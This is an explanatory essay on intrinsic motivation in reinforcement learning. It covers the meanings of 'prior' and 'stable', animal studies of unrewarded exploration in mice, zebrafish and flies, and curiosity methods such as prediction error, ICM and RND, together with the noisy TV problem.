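# Intrinsic motivation without reward: can a fixed prior keep self-generated drives stable?

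## What is a self-generated drive, and what would make it stable?

Intrinsic motivation is the readiness to do something for its own sake rather than for an external reward such as a grade or a meal. The psychologist Harry Harlow used the term in 1950 to describe rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without such a reward, as Barto (2012) recounts in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. Computer scientists later adopted the term in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, sometimes with a simulated body) improves by trial and error. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the idea with two students who do the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade.

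Self-generated behaviour in animals tends to be orderly. A baby crawling around a room has no task, yet its touching, mouthing and wandering have a visible structure. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, a write-up of a 2026 seminar, Hadi compares the baby with a simulated swimmer that had curiosity as its only reward and twitched its joints in place. One proposed remedy is a prior, some structure that the agent has before it starts to learn and that learning does not change. Whether a prior makes a self-generated drive stable depends on what the prior fixes and what "stable" means, and researchers use both "prior" and "stable" in several senses.

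### The learning loop and two kinds of reward

At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. It then receives the next observation together with a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes is its policy. The agent learns to raise its return, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which later rewards usually count for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

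Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Textbook diagrams of this loop place the source of the reward, the "critic", in the agent's environment. Barto argues that in animals the critic is inside the body, because the "agent" in the diagram corresponds only to the part of the nervous system that learns from reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that all of an animal's reward signals have internal sources, and that no computational feature sharply separates the intrinsic ones from the extrinsic ones. They place rewarded behaviours on a continuum according to how directly each bears on evolutionary success.

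As a working distinction, extrinsic reward is a score that the environment or the designer gives the agent for a task, such as points in a game, and intrinsic reward is a score that the agent computes from its own predictions, memory, needs or skills. A drive is the rule that produces an intrinsic reward, or the animal tendency that such a rule is based on. Hunger counts as intrinsic under this distinction, although psychologists commonly class food as an extrinsic reward. Only the score is self-generated, because a programmer writes the rule, such as a curiosity formula, and the agent just calculates the score from it.

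Most work in the field combines the two kinds of reward. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the total as

$$r = r^e + \eta\, r^i$$

where $r^e$ is the extrinsic reward, $r^i$ the intrinsic one, and $\eta$ a weight. In this arrangement the intrinsic part is scaffolding. Caron and colleagues want it to fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings, so that it no longer pulls the policy away from the task, and they prove that bonuses for information gain do fade in this way. Without the task, the same property becomes a problem, because when the bonus has gone the agent has nothing left to learn from.

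A reward-free agent learns without extrinsic reward, though it may have intrinsic reward. Learning theory uses the term more strictly. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent collects no rewards while it explores. It then receives a reward function, possibly one chosen by an adversary, and must find a near-optimal policy from the data it has gathered. Work on animal-like agents uses the looser sense. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained virtual fruit flies with an intrinsic reward as their only learning signal.

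### World models and policy learning

Many drives depend on a world model, which learns to predict the agent's next observation from its current observation and action. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives the example of a baseball batter, who can hit a 100 mph fastball only by predicting when and where it will go. An agent can also score its predictions, and a drive can then reward surprise, improvement in prediction, or a mismatch between two predictors.

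*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the better-known use of world models, which is to generate trajectories without acting in the real environment so that an agent can practise in simulation. In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025), the virtual zebrafish's world model does no planning and only produces the intrinsic reward. Changes in the model therefore affect the fish's behaviour only through that reward.

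The policy itself needs a learning method. A policy-gradient learner runs its current policy for a while, estimates which actions led to a higher return than expected, and adjusts the policy to make those actions more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which repeats this cycle but removes the incentive for any one update to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%.

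On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with the 20% limit and −0.39 with no limit or penalty, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. But the limit applies only to single updates, so if the reward keeps shifting, many small updates can still change the policy a lot. The zebrafish and fruit fly studies both use PPO, and each compares many drives under the same learner, so differences in learning method don't explain why one drive yields steady behaviour and another does not.

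### Four meanings of "stable"

People who call a drive stable may have any of these in mind:

1. The reward rule stays the same. A given situation earns the same score early and late in training, which makes the reward stationary.
2. The policy converges. Further learning no longer changes how the agent acts.
3. A behavioural pattern recurs. Bouts, cycles or movements keep coming back in much the same form.
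4. The behaviour stays useful. It goes on doing some job, such as gathering information or keeping an animal alive.

An agent can have some of these without the others. In count-based exploration, the agent counts its visits $N(s)$ to each state $s$ and receives a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus for a room is 1 when the count is 1, a half when it is 4 and a tenth when it is 100, though the room has not changed. The agent may still be exploring the building usefully throughout. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) classes such bonuses as non-stationary, along with popular curiosity methods that compute the reward with a network whose weights keep changing. This matters because the standard convergence guarantees assume a stationary reward.

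Their remedy is to include the tally in what the agent observes. The same situation (this room, this many visits) then always earns the same score, and in their experiments agents explored better with that information than without it. So whether a reward is stationary can depend on what the agent can see. Creus Castanyer and colleagues illustrate this with a toy case in which the reward differs between odd and even time steps. The reward looks erratic to an agent with no clock, and the best policy has to alternate with the steps, so the best behaviour can keep changing even when the problem is fixed.

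An agent can easily converge by ceasing to move, but then it no longer explores. In the zebrafish simulations of Keller and colleagues, agents with standard curiosity drives ended up either completely active or completely passive. Real larval zebrafish in the matching experiment alternate between swimming and rest, so their activity keeps changing while the pattern of alternation stays stable.

How should a definition of convergence treat the alternating fish? By the standard one, as Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, state it, an agent has converged when its behaviour or performance in each state of the environment stops changing. The fish fails that test if the state of the environment means only the scenery, since it does two different things in front of the same scene. Abel and colleagues move the test inside the agent. They ask for the smallest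 number of internal states that could reproduce everything the agent will do from now on, and they count its behaviour as converged when that number can fall no further. An agent that pulls one lever of a slot machine forever needs one state. An agent that strictly alternates between two actions needs two, and it has converged just as fully. (The number is whole and never rises, so every agent with finite memory converges in this sense sooner or later. The number it arrives at is more informative than the fact that it arrives.)

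This kind of alternation requires some memory. The policies in both the zebrafish and the fruit fly study have recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Kutscher and colleagues also freeze each policy before they test it, so their virtual fly can turn left after a stretch of walking straight without any change to its policy.

Drift, by contrast, is a lasting change in behaviour during learning when the environment has not changed. An agent that alternates steadily between swimming and resting is not drifting, but it would be if its rests grew longer over training until it never swam. A flat learning curve is weak evidence against drift, because Abel and colleagues prove that, in general environments, performance and behaviour can settle at different times.

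Usefulness is the hardest of the four to secure. An agent with a fixed reward for warmth finds the heater and stays there, with a stationary reward, a converged policy and nothing more to discover. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that even perfectly maximising a drive built for exploration does not guarantee good exploration. They judge exploration by how well an agent's history could stand in for the experience it would have had under other policies. In a simple environment they constructed, particular versions of four well-known drives (visit counts, prediction error, information gain, and empowerment, a reward for having control over what happens next) all have maximising policies that are worse than some alternative by this standard. They also give conditions under which existing drives do lead to the best exploration.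 Evidence that an agent has learned to maximise its drive is therefore not enough to show that it explores well.

We also have to specify what function a drive serves. A fish that rests after futile swimming, for example, may save energy without learning anything new about its surroundings.

### Four kinds of prior

In Bayesian statistics a prior is a starting belief that data then revise. The agents of Caron and colleagues begin with such a belief about how their environment works and update it with each new observation, so the starting point matters less and less. The proposal about stable drives needs something stronger, a prior that stays put while the agent learns. Four different things can stay put:

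- A prior over dynamics fixes expectations about how the world responds to action. Keller and colleagues train a world model while their virtual fish swims freely in water with gentle currents, and then freeze it. A frozen world model from the home environment is an ecological prior.
- A prior over preferred states fixes where some variable should be, as with a human body temperature near 37 °C. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, discuss theories in which animals track both their current and their desired internal states.
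- A prior over rewards fixes which experiences score. Singh and colleagues think it likely that evolution made exploration and play rewarding in themselves, because they helped ancestors to reproduce.
- A prior over behaviour fixes what the agent can do, or what it does by default. The fly policies of Kutscher and colleagues pick one of seven moves, such as "forward", "hard left" or "groom", every tenth of a second, and fixed controllers turn the choice into joint movements.

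Preferred states and rewards overlap, since a target temperature plus a penalty for missing it amounts to a reward rule. They differ in whether the body's condition changes the value of an outcome. If an animal has a target energy level, food is worth more to it when it is hungry than when it is full, while a fixed liking for sweetness makes sugar rewarding in both cases.

Priors over behaviour can also be softer. In *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent has a default policy $\pi_0$, and the method subtracts $\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_0]$ from each step's reward. This term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from the default ones. The agent can still do something unusual if the reward outweighs this penalty, whereas a virtual fly with only seven moves can't make an eighth, whatever the reward.

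Whether a prior helps depends on the prior and the kind of stability in question, because these priors act on different parts of the loop. A fixed reward rule delivers a stationary reward by definition, but the agent by the heater shows that this guarantees little about usefulness. A target temperature can hold the body steady only if behaviour keeps changing with the weather. A frozen model of home water gives the agent a constant standard of comparison, but another rule must determine whether unfamiliar water should attract or repel it.

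Fixed controllers produce recognisable movements regardless of the drive. If a fly agent's curiosity faded to nothing, it would still walk like a real fly because its controllers replay recorded steps, so its gait is not evidence about its drive. The zebrafish agents of Keller and colleagues have no library of ready-made movements and set the torque at five joints directly. A regular rhythm of swimming and rest is therefore harder for them to produce than a well-formed step is for the fly.

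## What do animals do when nothing rewards them?

In the early twentieth century, many psychologists explained learning by reward: a rat that turns left and finds food becomes more likely to turn left again. In 1929 the psychologist Hugh Blodgett tested whether rats could learn a maze that had no food in it. His rats ran a six-choice maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day, a second group from the third day, and a third group from the seventh. Until then, the second and third groups ate only later, in the home cage. Both improved little while the maze was empty, but their errors fell steeply within a few runs of finding food there.

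Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a larger version in 1930, with fourteen choice points. One group of hungry rats found no food in the maze for ten days, then found some on the eleventh. The next day they made about as few errors as rats that had found food on every run. One meal can't teach a rat fourteen turns, so these rats must have learned much of the layout during the ten days without food, although their error counts didn't show it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

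The maze experiment is good evidence that learning doesn't need a reward, but weaker evidence for a drive to explore. The experimenters put the rats in the maze, and an animal that has to walk somewhere may learn the route as a by-product. Critics also pointed out that an experimenter lifted each rat out at the end of its run, which may have been a small reward.

Recent work with mice avoids part of this problem because the animals move freely. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice exploring a new arena learned which of several routes to a shelter was shortest before anything had threatened them. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, put mice in a three-dimensional labyrinth that the experimenters could rearrange. The mice learned a complex route within a few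 rewards, and computational modelling suggests that much of this learning happened before the first reward, as each mouse built a model of the maze.

### Why hunger was a poor explanation

In 1950, the dominant theory of motivation was drive reduction, which held that a bodily deficit such as hunger pushes an animal to act, and that relieving the deficit strengthens the action. Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys were hard to explain with this theory. That year, Harlow and two colleagues left a mechanical puzzle made of latches in monkeys' cages for twelve days. The monkeys learned to take it apart without any reward. When the experimenters later put food inside, the monkeys tended to do worse. In another of Harlow's experiments, two monkeys kept dismantling a six-part puzzle over the course of ten hours.

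In 1959 the psychologist Robert White argued that adding an "exploratory drive" or a "manipulation drive" to drive-reduction theory left the theory without content. Hunger involves a deficit in the body, an act that ends it (eating) and relief afterwards. White found none of these in exploration. Lacking a puzzle causes no deficit in a monkey's body, and animals often seek more stimulation when the theory predicts they should want less.

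White proposed a separate motive to deal effectively with one's surroundings. Kutscher and colleagues trace empowerment (a reward for control) and related artificial drives to this idea. White also thought the motive was weaker than hunger or fear and affected behavior mainly when neither was strong. If so, an animal should stop exploring when other needs become pressing and resume once they are met, and an interruption would not mean that the motive had changed.

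### The order in which mice explore

None of these experiments tracked what unrewarded animals do from minute to minute. In 2009 Ehud Fonio, Yoav Benjamini and Ilan Golani attached a large arena to each mouse's home cage and let the mouse, which was neither hungry nor thirsty, decide whether to enter during a long session. The mice explored in round trips from the doorway that grew longer with repetition. Early trips kept to the wall, and later ones left it for the open floor, which added a second dimension to the movement. New kinds of movement appeared in much the same order in every mouse.

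Wexler, Benjamini and Golani (2018), in *Vertical exploration and dimensional modularity in mice*, added a wire mesh to the arena wall so that the mice could climb. Again the mice used the doorway as a reference point and set up a path along the foot of the wall. From that path they made forays towards the centre and up the mesh. The vertical forays developed in their own order. The mice first reared against the wall, then made straight climbs of increasing height, then milled about in one stretch at the top, and then made longer and longer trips along the upper edge.

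An individual mouse's movements become less predictable as it gets used to the place, so its policy is not converging during the session. The stability is unusual because it lies in the course of this change, which recurs. An artificial agent could match the average activity of these mice, or even their final behaviour, without following that course.

Fading fear may be a cause as well as growing familiarity. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, note that mice in an exposed arena took several hours to complete one lap of the perimeter. They suggest that the urge to explore was competing with fear of open space. Their own experiment used tunnels, a natural setting for a burrowing animal.

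### A night in a labyrinth

Their maze had one entrance and branched through six successive forks into 64 dead ends. A short tunnel connected it to an ordinary cage. Each of 20 mice had access to the maze for seven hours in the dark, with no training and no experimenter present. Ten had gone without water for up to a day and could drink only at a port in one of the dead ends. The other ten had food and water in the cage but none in the maze. The researchers excluded one of these because it barely entered the maze, leaving nine unrewarded mice.

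The thirsty mice all found the port in under 2,000 seconds. After about ten drinks they had learned to reach it efficiently, by a route that takes six correct three-way decisions. But water accounts for little of what they did. After a drink, they went off to explore about 90% of the time, although the port would give another drop after 90 seconds. The two groups were close on most measures:

| Measure | Thirsty mice, water in the maze | Sated mice, no reward in the maze |
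| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the night spent in the maze | 47% | 44% |
| Share of maze time spent exploring | 84% | 95% |
| Search efficiency (1 is perfect) | 0.385 | 0.384 |
| Second-half efficiency as a share of first-half | 74% | 81% |
| Uncertainty about the next turn (1.585 bits if random) | 1.216 bits | 1.261 bits |

Search efficiency measures how quickly a mouse covers the dead ends. Rosenberg and colleagues counted the visits $N_{32}$ that a mouse needed before it had seen half of them, and defined

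$$E = \frac{32}{N_{32}}$$

A mouse that never repeated itself would score 1. One mouse needed 76 visits and so scored 0.42, while a simulated walker that chose randomly at each junction scored 0.23.

Three habits account for most of the mice's advantage over the random walker. The mice tend to continue through a junction instead of turning back, they alternate left and right turns, and they mildly prefer a side branch to the straight corridor. The researchers measured these tendencies as four probabilities per mouse and built a simulated walker that used them. It reached about 87% of the real animal's efficiency, compared with 60% for the random walker, although it stored only its last move and did not track its location.

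The same habits explain some behaviour that looks like a preference for places. The mice visited the most popular dead ends more than ten times as often as the least popular, and the outer ones 2.2 times as often as the inner ones. The simulated walker visited the outer ones 1.97 times as often, although it had no preference for any location. An observer could easily conclude that such an animal has a drive to patrol the edges.

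Each of the four probabilities had a standard deviation below 0.03 across all 19 mice, whether thirsty or sated, male or female. None of the mice had seen a maze before. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the turning rules may be innate, since tunnels are part of the natural habitat of mice and genes strongly influence how mice build them. If they are right, the rules are a prior over behaviour. The suggestion still needs to be tested, because a uniform upbringing might also make laboratory mice behave alike. The researchers propose comparing mice with different genes and different early experience.

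A turning rule explains how a mouse moves through the maze, but not why it goes in, or why it keeps going in for seven hours when there is nothing there to eat or drink. Every mouse was most likely to re-enter the maze immediately after returning to its cage, and the rate of re-entry fell by a factor of four over the next minute. The theory that curiosity is an appetite like hunger, which exploration satisfies, predicts the opposite.

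Rosenberg and colleagues offer two explanations. The mouse may have come back only to check that the way home was still open, or the contrast between the dull cage and the maze may be greatest at that moment. As a direct test, they propose keeping mice out of the maze for some hours to see whether they then explore more, as a hungry animal eats more.

The mice kept exploring all night by much the same rules, but their search efficiency fell by an average of 23% between the first and second halves of their time in the maze. Their walking speed settled within about 50 seconds and then stayed constant. The maze had not changed, so the fall in efficiency may be a mild case of drift, though one night is too short to tell whether it would last. Exact constancy would therefore be the wrong standard for an artificial agent.

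The turning rules also can't fully explain efficient search. Zheng and colleagues tested mutant mice that lack the neocortex and the hippocampus, brain areas that researchers often credit with rapid learning and memory. These mice could still learn routes, generalise to similar problems and remember the task for weeks. Their main deficit was that they started learning later, because they explored inefficiently. Good exploration evidently depends in part on the missing tissue, even if a walker with four fixed probabilities can imitate most of that exploration.

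### Variety that does not wear off

A mouse exploring a labyrinth might be looking for something useful, such as a new exit. It is harder to explain this way why mice work for changes in light and sound, as they did in studies by Olsen and Winder (2012) and Dickson and Mittleman (2020). Kutscher and colleagues infer from these studies that mice like highly variable stimulation whether or not they learn anything from it, and that the preference persists, and even grows, once the mice know what their actions will produce.

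If mice valued such stimulation only for what it taught them, their interest should have faded as they became familiar with the arrangement. Kutscher and colleagues conclude that animals also seek varied experience for its own sake, and they use the finding to support artificial drives that reward an agent for a wide range of observations. A simpler possible explanation is that a test chamber is bare, so a changing light may be worth some effort there even to an animal that would ignore it in a field.

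### How a zebrafish gives up and tries again

The experiments so far show steady behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it. Biologists have traced much more of the mechanism behind futility-induced passivity, the pause in swimming that larval zebrafish make after repeated failure. Yu Mu and colleagues were able to describe it in 2019 because the larvae are transparent, so a microscope can record most of the brain at once while the fish behaves. Kutscher and colleagues put the recordings at more than 200,000 cells, including neurons and astrocytes. Astrocytes are glial cells that don't fire electrical impulses as neurons do, but the calcium level inside them rises and falls over seconds.

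When a larval zebrafish sees the scene below it drift forwards, it swims forwards by reflex to keep its place, as it would if a current were carrying it backwards. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, used this reflex in an experiment where gel held the fish still but left its tail free. A projector showed stripes drifting forwards on the floor, and a computer tracked the tail. In the closed loop, each swim made the stripes slide backwards, as if the fish had moved ahead. In the open loop, the stripes kept drifting forwards whatever the tail did.

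Mu and colleagues worked out the main sequence that follows when the loop opens, and Chen and colleagues filled in the chemistry of the fourth step:

1. The fish swims and the expected visual motion doesn't come. It swims harder, with large, struggling tail movements.
2. A cluster of neurons in the hindbrain fires in response to the failed swims. These neurons release noradrenaline, also called norepinephrine, which in many animals raises arousal and effort.
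3. The noradrenaline acts on nearby astrocytes, and their calcium rises further as failures add up. In effect the astrocytes keep a running total of failed attempts.
4. The astrocytes release ATP, a molecule that cells use both as fuel and as a signal. Enzymes outside the cells turn it into adenosine, which excites a group of neurons that suppress swimming.
5. The fish stops for tens of seconds. Calcium and ATP fall back over a similar period, and the fish then tries again. If the loop is still open, the cycle repeats.

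The noradrenaline neurons therefore increase effort quickly and later shut it down through the slower astrocytes.

Recordings alone would leave open the possibility that the astrocytes were only reacting to the struggle. Mu and colleagues therefore intervened at both ends. Destroying cells in the pathway weakened the pause, and artificially activating the astrocytes brought swimming to a stop. Chen and colleagues went further by separating the pause from the burst of effort that comes before it:

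| Intervention by Chen and colleagues | Burst of effort | Pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block the receptors through which noradrenaline raises astrocyte calcium | Unchanged | Suppressed |
| Release extra ATP in the fish with ultraviolet light | Unchanged in timing | Begins sooner |
| Block adenosine receptors with caffeine | Equally likely | Suppressed |
| Block a second type of noradrenaline receptor (beta receptors) | Much weaker | Reduced in some fish |

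Drugs spread through the whole animal, so none of these results alone can show that astrocytes cause the effect. The strongest evidence for that comes from fish the researchers bred to carry an extra calcium-removing pump only in their astrocytes. During futile swimming, these fish showed a smaller rise in astrocyte calcium, released less ATP and paused for a shorter time, but they otherwise behaved like their normal siblings. In a separate test, the researchers silenced the neurons with a drug and then activated the astrocytes directly. ATP still rose, so the astrocytes don't need active neurons to release it.

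The evidence that astrocytes help cause the pause is therefore strong, but it is less clear that they are the only cause. When Chen and colleagues gave caffeine, the swim-suppressing neurons still responded to futile struggles, but more weakly and for less time. Either the caffeine did not fully block the receptors or another signal also reaches those neurons.

The circuit shows how fixed parts can produce regular alternation. None of the five steps requires the fish to learn during the experiment or to become curious and then bored. A total builds up, crosses some level and drains away, and swimming stops and starts accordingly. Keller and colleagues chose this behaviour as the target for their virtual zebrafish, whose drive compares two learned predictors. Even if such an agent alternates like a real fish, the mechanism may be different.

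### Left-turning and right-turning flies

Unlike the mice in the labyrinth, which were steady and nearly identical, fruit flies can be steady individually but differ from one another. Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort (2015), in *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila*, built equipment that tracks the exploratory walking of hundreds of flies at once. Some flies chose left much more often than right, and others did the reverse, even among genetically identical flies raised in essentially identical conditions. The bias lasted for a fly's lifetime, but two left-turning parents did not pass it to their offspring.

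*Visuo-motor lateralization in Apis mellifera* notes that flies' walking biases don't match any bodily asymmetry that researchers have looked for, such as the direction in which the gut twists. The biases also aren't completely fixed. The same fly can have one bias in the light and another in the dark, and in *Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival*, flies raised alongside spiders differed more from one another than flies raised without them.

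In that study, many individual flies had a marked and lasting preference for turning to one side, but no group as a whole turned significantly more to either side. A model that produces only a fly with no preference would match the group average but be wrong about most of the flies. The virtual fly study therefore compares the spread of turning biases as well as their mean.

A fly with a lasting bias turns one way more often than the other. In *Neural correlates of future volitional action in Drosophila*, Brezovec and colleagues (2023) studied brain activity before individual turns. They imaged the whole brain while head-fixed flies walked on a floating ball in darkness, with no cue for when or where to turn. They collected about 20 billion measurements across thousands of bouts of walking. During a turn, activity differs between the left and right halves of much of the brain. In the inferior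 posterior slope, a small region linked to motor control, this difference appears more than ten seconds before the turn and predicts its direction.

Kutscher and colleagues describe the signal as weakly but significantly predictive from about 15 to 8 seconds before a turn, so it does better than guessing but is still often wrong. Because this is a correlation, the early asymmetry may be part of how the fly chooses a direction, or it may be a slowly changing state that makes one direction more likely without determining the choice. Recent movements are another possible source of prediction. Rosenberg and colleagues found that a mouse's last few locations are quite informative about its next turn. The fly recordings do establish that some of the structure in spontaneous walking is present in the brain well before it is visible in the legs.

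### What "unrewarded" leaves in place

In all these experiments, "unrewarded" means that the experimenter withheld a reward, which is little evidence of what the animal wanted. Blodgett's rats and the unrewarded rats of Tolman and Honzik were hungry, and a hungry rat in an empty maze may well be searching for food. The sated mice of Rosenberg and colleagues are better evidence, since food and water were always available in their cage. But they may also have wanted safety. When the experimenter lifted the cage lid in the morning, some of them escaped into the maze, so by then it was a refuge as well as a place to explore. The mice that learned escape routes before any threat appeared also gained knowledge that could later save their lives.

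Inherited preferences are even harder to remove. A mouse enters the labyrinth with whatever its ancestors evolved for living in tunnels. The zebrafish gains no food by swimming against the stripes, but it has an innate tendency to hold its position, and its swimming is futile when it fails to do so. Without that tendency, it would have nothing to give up on. The pause therefore depends on at least two fixed things, a preferred outcome and a circuit that responds when effort doesn't produce it, and we can't tell from the experiment how either would work without the other.

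The futility circuit may also serve the body's needs more directly. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* (2026) reports that the same cluster of noradrenaline neurons takes part in the response to low oxygen. Destroying the cluster reduced the response to low oxygen in many neurons and astrocytes. Stimulating it for 60 seconds changed swimming and breathing much as a real shortage does. Hard swimming uses oxygen, so the pause after a futile struggle may help regulate the fish's oxygen supply.

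## Why does curiosity about prediction errors get stuck or drift?

The simplest artificial form of curiosity rewards an agent whenever its world model predicts wrongly. A large error suggests that the agent has found something it doesn't understand yet. An agent that looks for large errors should therefore leave familiar places for unfamiliar ones, roughly as the mice in the labyrinth did. Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, proposed such a drive for neural networks. In modern notation, the reward for one step is

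$$r_t = \| f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \|^2$$

where $s_t$ is the present observation, $a_t$ the action, $s_{t+1}$ the next observation and $f$ the world model's prediction of it. The double bars and the square mean that we square the error in each component (each pixel, say) and add up the results.

The world model trains on the agent's own experience, so its error in any one place should shrink with practice, and the agent should then move on. Sometimes the error never shrinks, and the agent stays where it is. Even when the error does shrink, the policy may not settle, because whatever the agent has just learned to do stops earning a reward.

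### Noise and ignorance in a single number

Suppose the outcome of an action is a number $Y$ that varies from one try to the next, with mean $\mu$. The model predicts $f$. The error $Y - f$ is the sum of two gaps, $Y - \mu$ and $\mu - f$, so its expected square is

$$E[(Y-f)^2] = E[(Y-\mu)^2] + 2(\mu - f)\,E[Y-\mu] + (\mu - f)^2$$

The deviations of $Y$ from its own mean average out to zero, so the middle term vanishes and leaves

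$$E[(Y-f)^2] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\mu - f)^2}_{\text{the model's own error}}$$

The reward combines two kinds of uncertainty, which Caron and colleagues call aleatoric and epistemic. Learning reduces only the epistemic part, and the size of the reward doesn't show which part is large. Caron and colleagues warn that a bonus that mixes the two may persist in places the agent already understands.

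Consider a room with a lever and a screen. Pulling the lever always lights a lamp, which we can write as 1. The screen shows 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. A predictor that starts at 0.5 for both has the same error on both:

| Stage of learning | Prediction for the lamp | Error at the lever | Prediction for the screen | Error at the screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
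| Partly learned | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fully learned | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The lever's error comes entirely from ignorance, so it falls to 0 as the agent learns. The screen's error comes entirely from noise, and the best possible prediction, 0.5, still leaves an average squared error of 0.25. Always predicting 1 would be wrong half the time and raise that average to 0.5. At first the agent has no reason to prefer either object, but after a few pulls the screen gives more reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching the screen forever has a value of 0.25/0.01 = 25, compared with 0 for pulling a mastered lever, so the agent ends up at the screen.

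The agent has stopped learning anything, but it is still "stable" by two of the four meanings of the word, because the reward at the screen no longer changes and the policy has converged. A test for convergence alone would miss this failure.

This is the noisy TV problem, named after a thought experiment in which an agent faces a television showing static. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), it emerged soon after the first proposal. Schmidhuber's second 1991 paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, already described an agent that seeks situations where it expects to learn something, an early form of learning progress. But improvement is harder to measure than error, and much of the later work kept using error but changed what the agent had to predict.

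### Predicting only what the agent can affect

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. An agent that predicts pixels would stay curious about the leaves forever because it can't predict the position of every leaf, even though the leaves don't matter to it. The researchers wanted the agent to predict only what it controls and what can affect it, such as another driver's car.

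Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) approximates this in four steps:

1. An encoder $\phi$ compresses each camera image into a shorter list of numbers, its features.
2. An inverse model receives the features from before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. It trains together with the encoder, so the features come to contain whatever helps to identify the action.
3. A forward model predicts the next features from the present features and the action.
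4. The forward model's error becomes the reward:

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2} \left\| \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \right\|^2$$

Here $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$ is the forward model's prediction, $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the encoder's output for the actual next image, and $\eta$ scales the reward. Moving leaves don't help predict the agent's action, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them, and their randomness should stay out of the reward.

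To test this, Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the agent's view in a 3D maze with white noise. The agent with ICM still got a perfect score at reaching the goal. An agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse, though it had managed the same task without the noise.

### A television with a remote control

The agent's actions did not affect the noise in that test. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) let the agent control it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They had trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. In 75% of the Atari games they tried, an agent with ICM-style features scored higher than a random agent, although it never received the score. The noisy TV problem had not shown up in these games, so they built an environment to produce it.

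The environment was a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forwards, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing. The only reward was 1 point for reaching the goal. The agent didn't find the goal in any trial with this reward alone, but it typically learned to reach the goal every time when a curiosity reward was added.

The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both ICM-style features and fixed random-network features, although in long runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

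ICM's filter would fail here because its inverse model can identify a channel change only if the encoder represents the picture, and the forward model can't predict which picture will come next. These agents also had a reward at the goal, which gave them a reason to leave the television that a reward-free agent would lack.

### A fixed random network

Random Network Distillation (RND) takes a different approach and gives the agent a prediction problem that contains no chance. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, define its reward as

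$$r(x) = \left\| \hat{f}(x; \theta) - f(x) \right\|^2$$

where $x$ is an observation. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, so it assigns to every observation an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The predictor $\hat{f}$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, trains to reproduce those lists for the observations the agent has met. It tends to do well on observations like those it trained on and badly on others, so its error indicates novelty.

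Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit they included, the smaller the predictor's error on new images of it.

RND would work on our screen, which shows only two pictures. The predictor learns both, and the reward falls to zero as it does at the lever. RND removes the attraction to chance itself but not to variety, so a television with an endless supply of new pictures would still attract the agent, because each picture is an observation it hasn't met before.

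RND did very well on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player may need hundreds of correct steps to get from one reward to the next. With the game's own reward included, the agent with RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity and 4,753 for an average human. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation averaged only 400, which was worse than the agent with no curiosity.

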